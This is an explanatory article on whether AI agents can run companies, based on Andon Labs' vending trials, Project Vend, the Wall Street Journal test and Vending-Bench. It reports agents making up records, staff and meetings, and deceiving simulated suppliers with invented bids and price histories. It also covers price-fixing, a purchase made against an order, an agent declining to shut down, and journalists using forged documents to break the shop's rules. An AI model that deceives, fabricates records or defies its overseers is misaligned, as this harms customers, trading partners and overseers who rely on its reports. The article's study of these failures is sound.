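# Whether AI agents can run an entire company, and how far the vending machine experiments carry over

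## What running a company involves, and why a vending machine became the test

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as email, a browser or a bank account. Since 2025 researchers and start-ups have put agents in charge of small businesses, starting with vending machines in offices, then a shop in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and several online firms. Some people conclude that agents will go on to run whole companies. Whether they are right depends largely on how well success with a vending machine predicts success in a bigger or messier business.

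In June 2026, Lukas Petersson, chief executive of Andon Labs, the company behind many of these trials, told an audience of chief operating officers that AI was "zero years" from running a vending machine business, maybe two years from running something like Walmart and maybe five from health care. Lichtenberg (2026), who covered the talk for Fortune in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, attributed the gaps to regulation and physical unpredictability rather than to the AI's intelligence. When an executive from the messaging company Slack asked how the agents cope with complexity, Petersson answered that the simpler the operation, the better the AI performs. A café or a shop is harder because it involves contractors, baristas and city regulators.

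The order of that ranking has better support than the dates. According to technews (2026), in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*, a Japanese summary of Andon's own account, the best models could run a vending machine at a profit by the end of 2025, while the shop and the café were still losing money in September 2026. There is no comparable evidence for "two years" or "five years", which Petersson offered as rough guesses. Petersson acknowledges this lack of evidence by advising large firms to let an AI run a shadow copy of the company in parallel and see where it fails.

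Even "zero years" needs some qualification. The AI Incident Database's *Andon Labs* page lists a December 2025 case in which an agent running a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal reportedly set prices to zero repeatedly and lost money. Before Petersson's talk, about 25 Fortune journalists tried out an Andon agent called Vendo, which was meant to buy items for the conference. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and then bought everything the night before. The goods arrived barely in time. Petersson explained that the agent is very good with a single task but "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at once, a weakness that counts against it for running a company like Walmart.

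### Who Andon Labs is

Petersson and Emil Fröberg founded the company as Vectorview in 2023, according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs* profile. Axel Backlund, now chief technology officer, joined later as a co-founder. The main customers are AI laboratories, which pay Andon to test how their models behave when acting on their own. *What happens when AI runs a store*, a report on the San Francisco shop in the newsletter Sources, gives the founders' goal as "the safe autonomous organization". The *Andon Labs* entry from Y Combinator, a start-up investor, has the blunter slogan "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop".

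So Andon gains when people take AI-run businesses seriously, whether they see them as promising or dangerous. Since September 2026 it has also offered Pion, a platform on which outsiders can hand a business to agents. This seems a good reason to discount its forecasts somewhat, but less of a reason to distrust its data, because the company has published many of its own failures. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covered seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, called the company's agents "clearly not ready" to manage businesses by themselves. None had made a meaningful profit, even though people stepped in regularly.

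### How an agent keeps working for weeks

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To run a business it needs a harness, meaning the software around the model that supplies memory, tools, instructions and checks. (Engineers also call this scaffolding.) The simplest harness is a loop:

1. The software sends the model its instructions and the recent history of the business.
2. The model replies with a request to use a tool, for example to email a wholesaler.
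3. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the history and starts again.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulated a vending business using a loop of this kind. At each step the model saw only the last 30,000 tokens of history (fragments of text somewhat shorter than an average English word). It could use anything older only if it had saved it in a notepad or database and then looked it up. A missed delivery can therefore come from a weak model or a poor harness, and it is often hard to tell which.

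The harness has to help preserve long-horizon coherence, the ability to keep facts, plans and rules consistent over weeks or months of work. Longer jobs are more likely to fail because errors compound. If a job has 100 steps that must all succeed, and each has a 99% chance of success, the whole job succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each step is 99.9% reliable, the figure rises to about 90%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody can repair them. With a vending machine, a mistake such as a wrong price on a chocolate bar loses little money, and the agent can correct it the next day.

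AI providers charge for each token a model reads or writes, and the total is the token cost of the business. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, listed GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, at $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. Most runs of Vending-Bench used around 25 million tokens. If the model read 24 million of those and wrote one million, the run would cost $150 at GPT-5.5's prices, before any discount for text the model had already read. That is 30% of the $500 each simulated business started with.

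A harness can also include an approval gate, which holds an action until a person accepts it. A customer of one of Andon's vending agents pretended to have a million dollars to spend on new language-processing algorithms. The agent wrote an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to ask about licensing some. A person reviewed the email and stopped it. The gate worked, but it also meant that a person made the final decision about what the business did.

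### What a company has to do

There is no standard list of a company's functions. The nine below cover most of what an owner or management team is responsible for, and the right-hand column shows how much running a vending machine involves each one.

| Function | Does a vending machine need it? |
|---|---|
| Choose what to sell | Yes, for a small number of slots |
| Buy stock | Yes, usually by email from wholesalers |
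| Set prices | Yes |
| Sell and deal with customers | Partly: the machine makes the sale, though customers may ask for special orders or discounts |
| Hire and manage people | No: someone restocks the machine for a fee |
| Keep accounts | In a simple form: cash, stock and running costs |
| Obey the law | A little: mainly refusing to supply illegal goods |
| Raise and allocate money | No fundraising, and little to decide beyond how much cash to turn into stock |
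| Change strategy | Seldom, and mostly by changing the range of products |

Backlund and Petersson list even fewer tasks for their agent. It has to buy from suppliers, stock the machine, set competitive prices, collect the takings and cover the daily costs. A second AI model handles the physical tasks, standing in for the human or robot who would fill the machine in real life.

Andon chose a vending machine because it is simple to run. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview with the two founders, Backlund recalled that people had begun talking about autonomous companies in early 2025, and that Andon wanted to know how well an agent could manage the "probably simplest business" there is. Each task is easy, so when a run goes wrong, the likely cause is the length of the work. A score in dollars also has no ceiling, whereas a test scored in percentages can't separate the best models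 once they all get close to 100. Andon had a safety motive too. Backlund and Petersson pointed out that many scenarios in which AI becomes dangerous require it to acquire capital, and a vending machine is a harmless place to watch for that ability.

When Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, let Andon set up a real vending machine in its office, it called a small vending business "a good preliminary test" of whether AI can manage economic resources. Anthropic's *Project Vend* report argues that failure at something this straightforward would suggest that management by AI is not close. That inference is sound, since an agent that cannot keep a fridge stocked will not run a supermarket chain. But success is much weaker evidence that an agent can run a company. It shows that the agent stays coherent through a long series of easy decisions, but next to nothing about whether it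 can hire, raise funds or deal with a regulator, because the vending business required none of these.

The vending machine lacks task complexity, which covers how many different decisions a business needs, how much they depend on one another, how long their results take to show, and how much happens outside software. Petersson's ranking is in effect a ranking by complexity. Walmart differs from a vending machine in all four respects, so experience with the machine cannot by itself justify a figure of two years.

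### Three meanings of "AI-run"

Much of the disagreement about AI-run companies comes from people using the phrase for different arrangements.

In the most modest version, the agent does most of the tasks, while a person stays in charge and makes the most important decisions. *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article for a Russian technology site, describes Pion as working this way, with a person setting the strategy and a coordinating system called Andonos dividing the work among models that have access to email, a phone, a browser and bank accounts.

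A stronger claim is that the agent makes all the decisions while people do the physical work. Petersson says Andon's shop and café have no human "decision-makers", though they do have human staff. At the San Francisco shop, an agent named Luna chose two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. The agent running the office machine at Anthropic was similarly told that it could hire people from Andon by the hour to restock it.

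The strongest claim is that a company needs no people at all. Petersson warned the executives that "AI-first companies that basically have no humans in them" could undercut established firms. Nobody has shown that a business handling physical goods can run this way. "There's no API for a coffee maker," Petersson joked, meaning that software has no way to operate one. A purely online business comes closer, although someone still has to open the bank account and take legal responsibility for the business.

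People retelling these results can easily present evidence for one arrangement as evidence for another. Lichtenberg described the premise of the first office machine as an agent running a business "entirely on its own, with no human input", yet Andon's 2025 safety report records regular human intervention across its machines. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reported that monthly revenue had grown by 127.7% at one of the three businesses, while at another it was still 3% below its level at purchase. These revenue figures do not measure profit, and they are compatible with all three arrangements because they do not show who approved what.

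From here on, full autonomy means that the agent makes every business decision and no person approves, corrects or rescues it. The agent can still pay people to do work such as stacking shelves, as a human manager can. If a person must approve some of its actions, the agent is not fully autonomous, at least for those actions.

### How to judge a case

Running a business at all is a weak test of an agent. Backlund told Latent Space that it "can be done today" in online commerce, where the chance of success is very low whoever is in charge, and called the businesses agents could run now "sloppy". More informative measures are profit after token costs, how often and in what ways humans had to rescue the agent, how honest it was with customers and authorities, and how long it ran. Andon's newest trial illustrates why all four are needed.

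In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (December 2026), leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each thought up and ran five real online businesses. All 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) put the combined loss at $2,742, excluding the cost of running the models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but still came first, because the ranking counted only profit and its average loss of $89 per business was the smallest.

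The rules of the trial allowed no human help, but Astra still filed 21 requests for it. Counting such requests is useful only if one also records what they were for. Someone who refills a shelf for a fee is doing a job the agent cannot do, but someone who vetoes an email or tells the agent something it ought to know is doing part of the management. The San Francisco shop is a clear example of the second kind of help. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten a policy it had written and needed a reminder before it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

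Honesty needs its own measure because a false statement can make an agent look more capable. Google's Gemini 4 Neon was the most independent of the three models in the December trial and completed tasks that the others passed to a person. It also twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 refused to invent any. At one of the companies that hosted Andon's machines in 2025, a vending agent had to explain its prices and made up a four-person pricing team. It named all four members when one of Andon's founders asked. Customers who believe such claims cannot hold the business to account.

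A run of 77 hours is too short to tell much about a company, and a new business with a human owner might well lose money in its first three days too. Short runs can also make an agent look better than it is. In the original Vending-Bench, the best model of early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept selling for an average of 102 simulated days before its sales stopped, so a one-month trial would usually have missed the failure. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page explains that the later version covers a full simulated year and scores each model by the money it has left at the end.

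## An office vending shop run by Claude

The best documented of these businesses began in spring 2025 as a small refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with baskets stacked on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic and Andon Labs called the trial Project Vend and the agent in charge Claudius. The shop lost money at first but was profitable in most weeks by the end of the year. Because both companies have described what they changed in between, the trial shows more clearly than a single run could what an agent needs to run a small business and how much of that people had to supply.

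### Phase one: a month of losses

The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 for about a month. According to the part of its instructions that Anthropic published, it owned a vending machine, was supposed to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, write emails, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack. Backlund told Latent Space that the harness used almost the same code as the Vending-Bench simulation, with the simulated parts replaced. Petersson said the work took about three days.

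Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder or drop a product, and how to answer customers. The agent's email tool could not send real emails, so Andon's staff, who also restocked the machine, played the wholesaler without its knowledge. Claudius was therefore buying from people who had no reason to cheat it, while an ordinary shopkeeper has to watch for suppliers who overcharge or fail to deliver.

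The founders had expected the agent to study which snacks sold and adjust the range. But the customers, nearly all Anthropic employees, used Slack to order whatever they could think of. One jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, a small and very heavy novelty, and others followed with orders for what Claudius called "specialty metal items". The agent handled some of these requests well. When someone wanted Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch goods. After an employee suggested taking pre-orders, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service. It also refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

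Claudius was much worse at making money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the US. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind, passing up about $85. It quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost, and the shop's value fell most steeply when it bought a lot of them to sell at a loss. It raised a price in response to demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the same drink was free from the staff fridge beside the shop. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

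Employees also talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted, and giving away some items, including a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic staff 25% off. On an item that cost the shop $2.40 and sold for $3, for example, the discount would turn a profit of 60 cents into a loss of 15 cents. When an employee pointed out that staff made up "99%" of its customers, so almost everyone could get the discount, Claudius agreed that this was an excellent point and announced a plan to get rid of the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

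The return of the discounts seems more telling than the bad prices. The agent could work out a sensible policy when somebody raised the matter, but did not keep to it once other customers asked for favours. Anthropic suggested that the causes were weak memory and the model's training as a helpful assistant, which made it too willing to grant requests. Petersson gave a similar account of the training. Andon had wanted an entrepreneur, which might stock an item if five other people asked for it too, but whenever someone asked Claudius for something, "it just did it". Better record-keeping would help with the memory problem but do little about this willingness to grant requests.

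The oddest failure began on the afternoon of March 31, 2025, when Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon employee called Sarah. After a real Andon employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract with Andon in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

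Claudius stopped claiming to be a person after it noticed that the date was April 1. Its notes then described a meeting with security, which never took place, in which it supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what set the episode off. Parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive (Claudius was using Slack when its instructions called it email), but that hardly explains why it claimed to be a person. For a business, the invented meeting is the more serious problem, because a false entry in the notes can mislead an agent for as long as it remains there, although this one happened to help end the episode.

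After a month of losses, Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius. It still argued that AI middle managers are "plausibly on the horizon", because better tools and models could fix many of the failures, and because firms could adopt an imperfect AI if it competed with people at a lower cost. Phase two was a fair test of whether the failures could be fixed.

### Phase two: a profit, after a redesign

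For phase two, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, the shop moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Nobody trained a model specially for shopkeeping. Apart from the newer models, most of the changes were to the harness:

| Change | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|
| Customer relationship management (CRM) software, which tracks customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries | Poor memory of past dealings |
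| The purchase cost of every item always in view | Selling stock at a loss |
| A web browser and deeper search | Little research into suppliers and prices |
| A required check of price and delivery time for each new product request | Quotes that were too low and delivery dates that were too early |
| Links for collecting payment before ordering goods | Customers who might not pay |
| A separate agent for merchandise, called Clothius | Heavy demand for custom clothing and gifts |
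| A "CEO" agent, called Seymour Cash | Indiscriminate discounts and free items |

Backlund told Latent Space about one more change. In phase one, a single agent had to switch between perhaps ten Slack conversations, each about a different order, and customers got poor service. Andon therefore split the agent into branches that each handled one conversation. The branches shared some memory so that customers still seemed to be talking to one shopkeeper.

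The finances improved. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, Anthropic's chart of weekly results showed heavy losses in April and May 2025 and unbroken profits from October. Anthropic was a little more cautious, saying that loss-making weeks had been "largely eliminated" but that the business still could not reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. By then Claudius had a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

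Anthropic gave no figure for token costs, so it is unclear whether the shop would have made money if it had paid for its own models. The amounts were small. In one message, the CEO agent celebrated revenue of $408.75 as more than double the target.

Clothius seems to have been a success. Its most popular custom product was an Anthropic stress ball, which according to The Decoder earned a margin of more than 40%, but hats with the shop's own brand name sold at a loss of about 50%. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes. This became much easier after Andon bought a laser etching machine and no longer had to send the cubes out for engraving, so the profit was partly due to equipment that people bought and operated.

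### Why checklists helped more than a boss

Seymour Cash, the CEO, had the job of putting pressure on Claudius. It set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in their shared Slack channel. Seymour Cash also announced that it had to approve all financial decisions and that margins had to be at least 50%. In the message about the $408.75, it told Claudius to "execute with discipline" and "build the empire". It also wrote that the shop was $12,287.25 short of its quarterly revenue target, although the other figures in the message imply a gap of $12,350.80.

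After the CEO arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But much of the leniency reappeared in other forms, as refunds tripled and store credits doubled. These can cost a shop far more than a discount does. A full refund on a $10 item gives up all $10 of revenue, while a 20% discount gives up $2. When Claudius asked to go easy on a customer, the CEO approved nearly nine in ten requests, though it refused more than 100. Anthropic thought the business may have started to make money in spite of its CEO.

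According to Backlund, Seymour Cash, the CEO, would begin by defending the margin. Claudius would answer that the customer was in a difficult situation, and after enough messages back and forth, the CEO would come to share that view and approve an exception. When left alone overnight, the two sometimes stopped discussing business and sent each other messages about "eternal transcendence". Backlund was annoyed to wake up and find that they had been "burning tokens" until morning.

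This is roughly what to expect when the supervisor and the supervised agent are the same model. Anthropic noted that Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, and a reviewer that makes the same mistakes as whoever it reviews will miss most of them. Petersson guesses that both agents were still helpful assistants underneath, whatever their instructions, and that a long conversation between them made them lose track of everything else. If so, the CEO's strict instructions affected how it began an argument much more than how it ended one.

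The required checks made Claudius look up a new product's price and delivery time before quoting either to a customer. Those facts came from outside the model, so a customer's excuses could not change them. The shop's prices went up and its promised waiting times got longer, and both became more realistic. Anthropic wrote that it had rediscovered that "bureaucracy matters", because a checklist works as a kind of institutional memory. That fits what happened in phase one, when Claudius dropped its own resolution about discounts within days. The checks came up again with every request because people had written them into its instructions.

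Anthropic did not test these changes one at a time, though. It introduced new models, new tools and firmer instructions over the same months, while employees were getting tired of haggling. Its conclusion that procedures helped more than the CEO is therefore a judgment based on close observation, not a controlled comparison. The evidence against the CEO is firmer because it rests on a count of what the CEO approved and refused.

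The arrangement has also improved with newer models. By June 2026, Backlund said, the two agents had divided the work quite sensibly. Seymour Cash ran new projects, such as a mystery box, while Claudius handled daily requests and was better at not quoting prices too low. They still got in each other's way. Once, Seymour Cash, the CEO, told Claudius not to make a purchase, but Claudius had already started the checkout and finished it before reading the message. The CEO replied that this was the third time Claudius had disobeyed an order, and that they would have to talk about its job.

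### Onions, wages and an election

The agents got better at setting prices, but their judgment about law and authority did not improve. In one case, an engineer at Anthropic asked whether the shop would agree in advance on a January price for a large quantity of onions. Seymour Cash called the idea brilliant and proposed terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, the middle of a range it had found online. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and the two sides would settle the difference between the agreed price and the January price in cash. If the January price had been $0.90 a pound, the shop would have owed $100.

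Another employee then told the agents about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans contracts of this kind, and the CEO cancelled the plan. The deal was poor even without the law, because the shop was taking on the risk of a price rise and charging nothing for it. Neither agent had considered whether such an unusual contract might be illegal, though a model of this generation could probably have described the Act if asked.

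Claudius also handled a report of shoplifting badly. It first proposed to message the thieves and demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then tried to recruit the employee who had reported the thefts as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When a colleague objected that it had no authority to employ anyone, it answered that the CEO would have to approve the job anyway, but the CEO approved requests too often for this to be much of a safeguard.

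Claudius asked staff to vote on a name for the new CEO agent. According to Petersson, one employee persuaded it that Tim Cook, then head of Apple, had agreed that every Apple employee backed a particular suggestion, and it recorded 164,000 votes. Someone else claimed, without evidence, that a whole section of Anthropic had voted for "Big Dawg", and then suggested changing that to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius seems to have confused naming the CEO with choosing one, and it announced that Mihir now ran the business. Petersson recalled that Mihir resigned the next day, while according to Anthropic the project's overseers had to take back control.

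In each of these cases, somebody in the office noticed the problem and told the agent or stepped in. A legal check on unusual contracts, like the price check, might well have caught the onion contract. It would not have helped with the election, where Claudius needed a way to verify who was speaking and what authority they had. People can keep adding procedures as such failures turn up, but each procedure covers only the situations its author thought of.

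### The Wall Street Journal trial

As Anthropic's staff lost interest in tricking the shop, the company invited the Wall Street Journal's newsroom to host a machine for three weeks from mid-November 2025 and test the set-ups from both phases. Joanna Stern, the Journal columnist who looked after the machine, described the test in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished.

The older version, on Sonnet 3.7, kept to its rules while only a handful of people could talk to it. Then Stern opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists. They persuaded it to drop its prices to zero and buy things the shop didn't need, and it ended up more than $1,000 in the red. After a week, the newer version took over, with Sonnet 4.5 and the CEO agent. It refused special requests until a reporter produced forged company documents suspending the CEO agent's powers. Both agents accepted the documents,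 and prices went back to zero.

During those same weeks, the business Claudius ran for Anthropic was making steady profits, according to the chart The Decoder described. So the phase two design could earn money once customers had mostly stopped attacking it, but it failed quickly when a new group started. Anthropic and Andon suspected that the model had lost track of its goals as instructions and conversations filled its context window, the text it can take into account at once. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, also said the model had fewer guardrails than the versions the company sells to the public.

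Stern considered the trial a complete disaster, while Graham saw it as enormous progress because earlier models would have done far worse. These views conflict less than they seem to. The trial tested security, since a crowd of reporters was trying to break the shop, and the result is weak evidence of how it would trade in an ordinary week. But a business open to the public can't choose its customers, and one person with a forged document was enough to break this one.

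### The shop in 2026

In June 2026 Petersson told Lichtenberg that after six months the office machine was doing so well that it became "a bit boring". After a year, he added, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." Andon had by then moved on to harder businesses. Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* quoted Andon as saying that running vending machines is "too easy for them now".

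Petersson's claim is hard to check because no person has run the same shop for comparison. In the interview with Latent Space, published the same week, Petersson also said that models remained "way worse than what the human would do" in Andon's simulated vending business. The human score in that simulation is only Andon's guess at what a decent operator would earn. Both remarks can be true, since a simulated business with no ceiling on its profits leaves more room for skill than a lunchroom fridge does, but together they make it difficult to treat the first as a finding.

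The statements from 2026 include no profit figures. The Latent Space interview described the office business only as "now profitable", and Andon's September account of its machines, which technews summarised, gave no amounts. Anthropic's charts from December 2025 therefore remain the best financial evidence, but they stop before the period Petersson was talking about.

Before Petersson's talk, about 25 Fortune journalists tested an agent called Vendo and immediately tried to break it. Vendo refused to buy edible insects, firearms or marijuana, which is legal in Arizona, where the conference took place. One editor used Claude to forge a letter on the hotel's letterhead, naming senior Fortune staff and telling Vendo to treat the request as official, but Vendo rejected that too. This looks like real progress, since forged documents had brought down the newsroom shop only about six months earlier.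 However, a few attempts by 25 people are a lighter test than the newsroom's three weeks with 70.

Vendo failed at ordinary work once dozens of requests arrived together. As with the imaginary security meeting of 2025, the agent's own records were false, this time about what it had bought, which it most needed to get right. Andon had tried to solve the overload problem in phase two by giving each conversation its own branch. That makes each request easier to handle, but the branches then have to keep one another informed, and the purchase that Claudius completed against instructions shows how two agents can fail to do so. It is hard to tell whether the model or the harness caused Vendo's trouble. Either way, a shopkeeper with a simple list of orders would probably have coped with 25 people, about the size of a small office.

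When a journalist asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a human, it declined. This refusal is harder to interpret. A shop agent should not close the business because a customer tells it to, but refusing the same request from its owner would be dangerous. The trial did not test whether Vendo would refuse its owner.

### What people still did, and who the customers were

Claudius never came close to full autonomy as defined earlier, at least in the two phases that Anthropic has described. People delivered the goods and filled the shelves, and at the Journal they also logged what was in the machine because it had no sensors. The stock could suffer as a result, since Claudius could not smell spoiled food as a shopkeeper on site would. Briefly's *Vending Machine Run by Claude More of a Disaster Than Previously Known* reports that Gideon Lewis-Kraus of The New Yorker visited Anthropic's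 lunchroom and found Japanese cider and a bag of mouldering potatoes in the fridge.

Anthropic also kept control of spending. In phase two, it gave Claudius no way to pay for anything, so that the agent always had to check with a person before buying. This requirement has since loosened. Backlund said that by mid-2026 the agents could place orders on Amazon themselves.

People contributed more by rescuing the agents than by stacking shelves. Anthropic wrote that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support", some of it to get them out of awkward situations with customers. People also did most of the work to turn the business around. They worked out why it was losing money, chose the new tools, wrote the checks and decided to add other agents. A human owner of a failing shop would have to do all of that alone. Backlund doubted that the models could do the same. He said that in Andon's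 tests they were "very bad at understanding what kind of tools they need". When Andon let them build their own inventory systems, they designed elaborate ones with parts they did not need.

In its prediction about middle managers, Anthropic was right that better tools and models would fix many of the early failures, and people kept buying and stocking what an agent told them to. But Seymour Cash, the agent whose job was most like a manager's, was the least successful part of phase two. The evidence up to the end of 2025 supports the more modest claim that an agent can run a small shop if people design its procedures and are available to help when it gets into trouble.

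Even that conclusion is uncertain, because the customers were unusual. Many of them worked for the company that built the model and treated the shop as a game, asking for everything from broadswords to methamphetamine. Few office vending machines get such requests, so the early losses probably exaggerate how badly the agent would have done elsewhere. But these customers also bought an unusual amount, including engraved tungsten cubes and branded stress balls, put up with long waits, and told the agent when it was about to break the law. An ordinary office would haggle less, but it would also buy fewer of the custom products that earned some of the best margins.

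## Simulated businesses, from one vending machine to a start-up

Nobody can rerun a real shop, so it is hard to tell which of the changes in Project Vend made the shop profitable. Live companies, such as the three that Skyfall AI bought, pose the same problem. With a simulated business, researchers can give every model the same money and market, repeat the run to see how much depends on luck, and change one setting at a time. They can also compress time. Most runs of the original Vending-Bench took five to ten hours, and the longest-lasting model got through 222 simulated days.

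These runs are long for AI tests. A slide by Petersson, reproduced by AI Engineer (2026), lists Vending-Bench 2 at 2,000 turns and the other tests at 175 or fewer. Most tests also stop once the agent has finished a set task, as in TheAgentCompany, where agents do office jobs at an imaginary software firm. A business has no set end point, so an early mistake can keep costing money for months.

### One machine, $500 and a fee of $2 a day

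In the original Vending-Bench of February 2025, an agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day to operate one machine. If it did nothing, its money would last 250 days. To make a profit, it had to keep repeating this cycle:

1. The agent uses a search engine to find popular products and the email addresses of nearby wholesalers.
2. It emails the wholesalers. If a firm exists in the real world, another language model writes its reply the next day, using information about the firm from the web.
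3. To place an order, the agent sends the product names, the quantities, a delivery address and an account number that the wholesaler can charge.
4. The goods reach a storeroom a few days later, and an email confirms their arrival.
5. The agent tells a second model to move goods into the machine's 12 slots, set prices and collect the cash.
6. Once a day the simulator works out what customers bought.

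For that last step, OpenAI's GPT-4o had invented three numbers for each product: its normal sales, a reference price, and how strongly sales react to price. If the third number were −2, charging 10% above the reference price would cut sales by about 20%. The simulator then adjusted for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products, and added random noise. The agent saw none of these numbers, but in its best run Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that sales rose at weekends.

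A run ended after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth, counting its cash, money still in the machine, and unsold stock at wholesale price. Backlund and Petersson ran nine models five times each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average and OpenAI's o3-mini with $907. Three more models ended slightly above $500, and four lost money.

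One person also played the agent's part for five hours, with the same tools and no prior knowledge of the task. The person finished with $844 after 67 simulated days, a gain of about $5.10 a day. o3-mini gained more in total, $407, because its runs lasted longer. It kept selling for 86 days on average, so it made at most about $4.70 a day. Sonnet beat the person on both total and daily gain.

The human baseline is weak because it comes from a single player, and the averages don't show how unreliable the models were. Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales. The human player thought they were very unlikely to go bankrupt, however many times they repeated the task.

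### How a late delivery could end a business

Most of the collapses began with confusion over a delivery date. When an agent ordered stock, it received an email with the expected delivery date. That morning it often assumed the goods had arrived, although they might come later in the day. It then told the second model to fill the machine and got an error because the storeroom was empty. A person would probably have checked again in the afternoon, but the agents tended to settle on a false explanation and act on it.

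In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent decided that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. When the software prompted it to continue, it replied that the business was dead and that only law enforcement could deal with the matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked for a delivery only once, before the goods arrived, and then accused the supplier of keeping its money. It wrote every day and shortened its notice of legal action from 30 days to one second. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent spent about 1,300 messages saying in ordinary sentences that it would use its tools, without ever calling them correctly.

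Agents rarely recovered. In one exception, after hundreds of useless messages, Gemini 2.0 Flash identified that a delivery email was dated later than its failed attempt to restock. It tried restocking again and made some sales.

In these cases, the business failed because the agent did not check the storeroom to see whether its belief was correct. The original error was tiny and easy to repair, so error compounding does not quite describe the failures, and better checking might have helped more than a lower error rate.

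A shortage of memory does not explain the collapses either. Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its history had filled the 30,000 tokens it could see. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini did worse when Backlund and Petersson gave it more memory.

### A full year, with suppliers who cheat

Vending-Bench 2, which Andon released in 2025, simulates a harder version of the same business. According to Epoch AI, it adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. Unsold stock no longer counts towards the score.

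Scores have risen quickly. In early 2026 Futurism reported an average of just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6. By September 2026 the leaders were well ahead of that, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Average balance after a year, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
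| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

The best models also seem to have stopped collapsing. GPT-6 Astra's result on Andon Labs' leaderboard is $15,515 plus or minus $1,074 over five runs. A single run that sold nothing would have made that range several times wider.

Andon estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, four times what GPT-6 Astra made, though nobody has shown this by playing the full year. In Andon's idea of a perfect strategy, the agent would find extremely valuable goods that no ordinary vending machine stocks and talk the suppliers into giving them away, which might work because the suppliers are also language models.

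This weakness matters because the agents mislead their suppliers. In the September runs, Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed to, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Opus 5 had fabricated rival bids in the run that produced its $11,182. A real wholesaler would probably catch some of these lies and stop supplying the machine, or sue. The scores therefore overstate what the same conduct would earn in a real market, though nobody has measured by how much.

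Honesty may also reduce an agent's earnings in the simulation. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) described the model as better aligned than its predecessors but worse at making money. Opus 4.8 still joined price-fixing cartels when competing against other agents, though less often than earlier models did. One model is not enough to establish a trade-off, and GPT-6 Sol beat Opus 5.5 by about $5,000 even though both deceived suppliers. But anyone choosing an agent by its Vending-Bench score alone could end up with a less honest one.

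### More machines and more shops

Running a single machine takes few decisions, and they hardly conflict. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 20 machines spread across factories, campuses, housing, shopping areas and offices. One agent ran them all for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan and a catalogue of 1,372 products. The machines shared a warehouse, and each visit to restock one cost 35 yuan. The researchers based demand on six months of sales records from a real vending company, but had to assume how customers react to prices.

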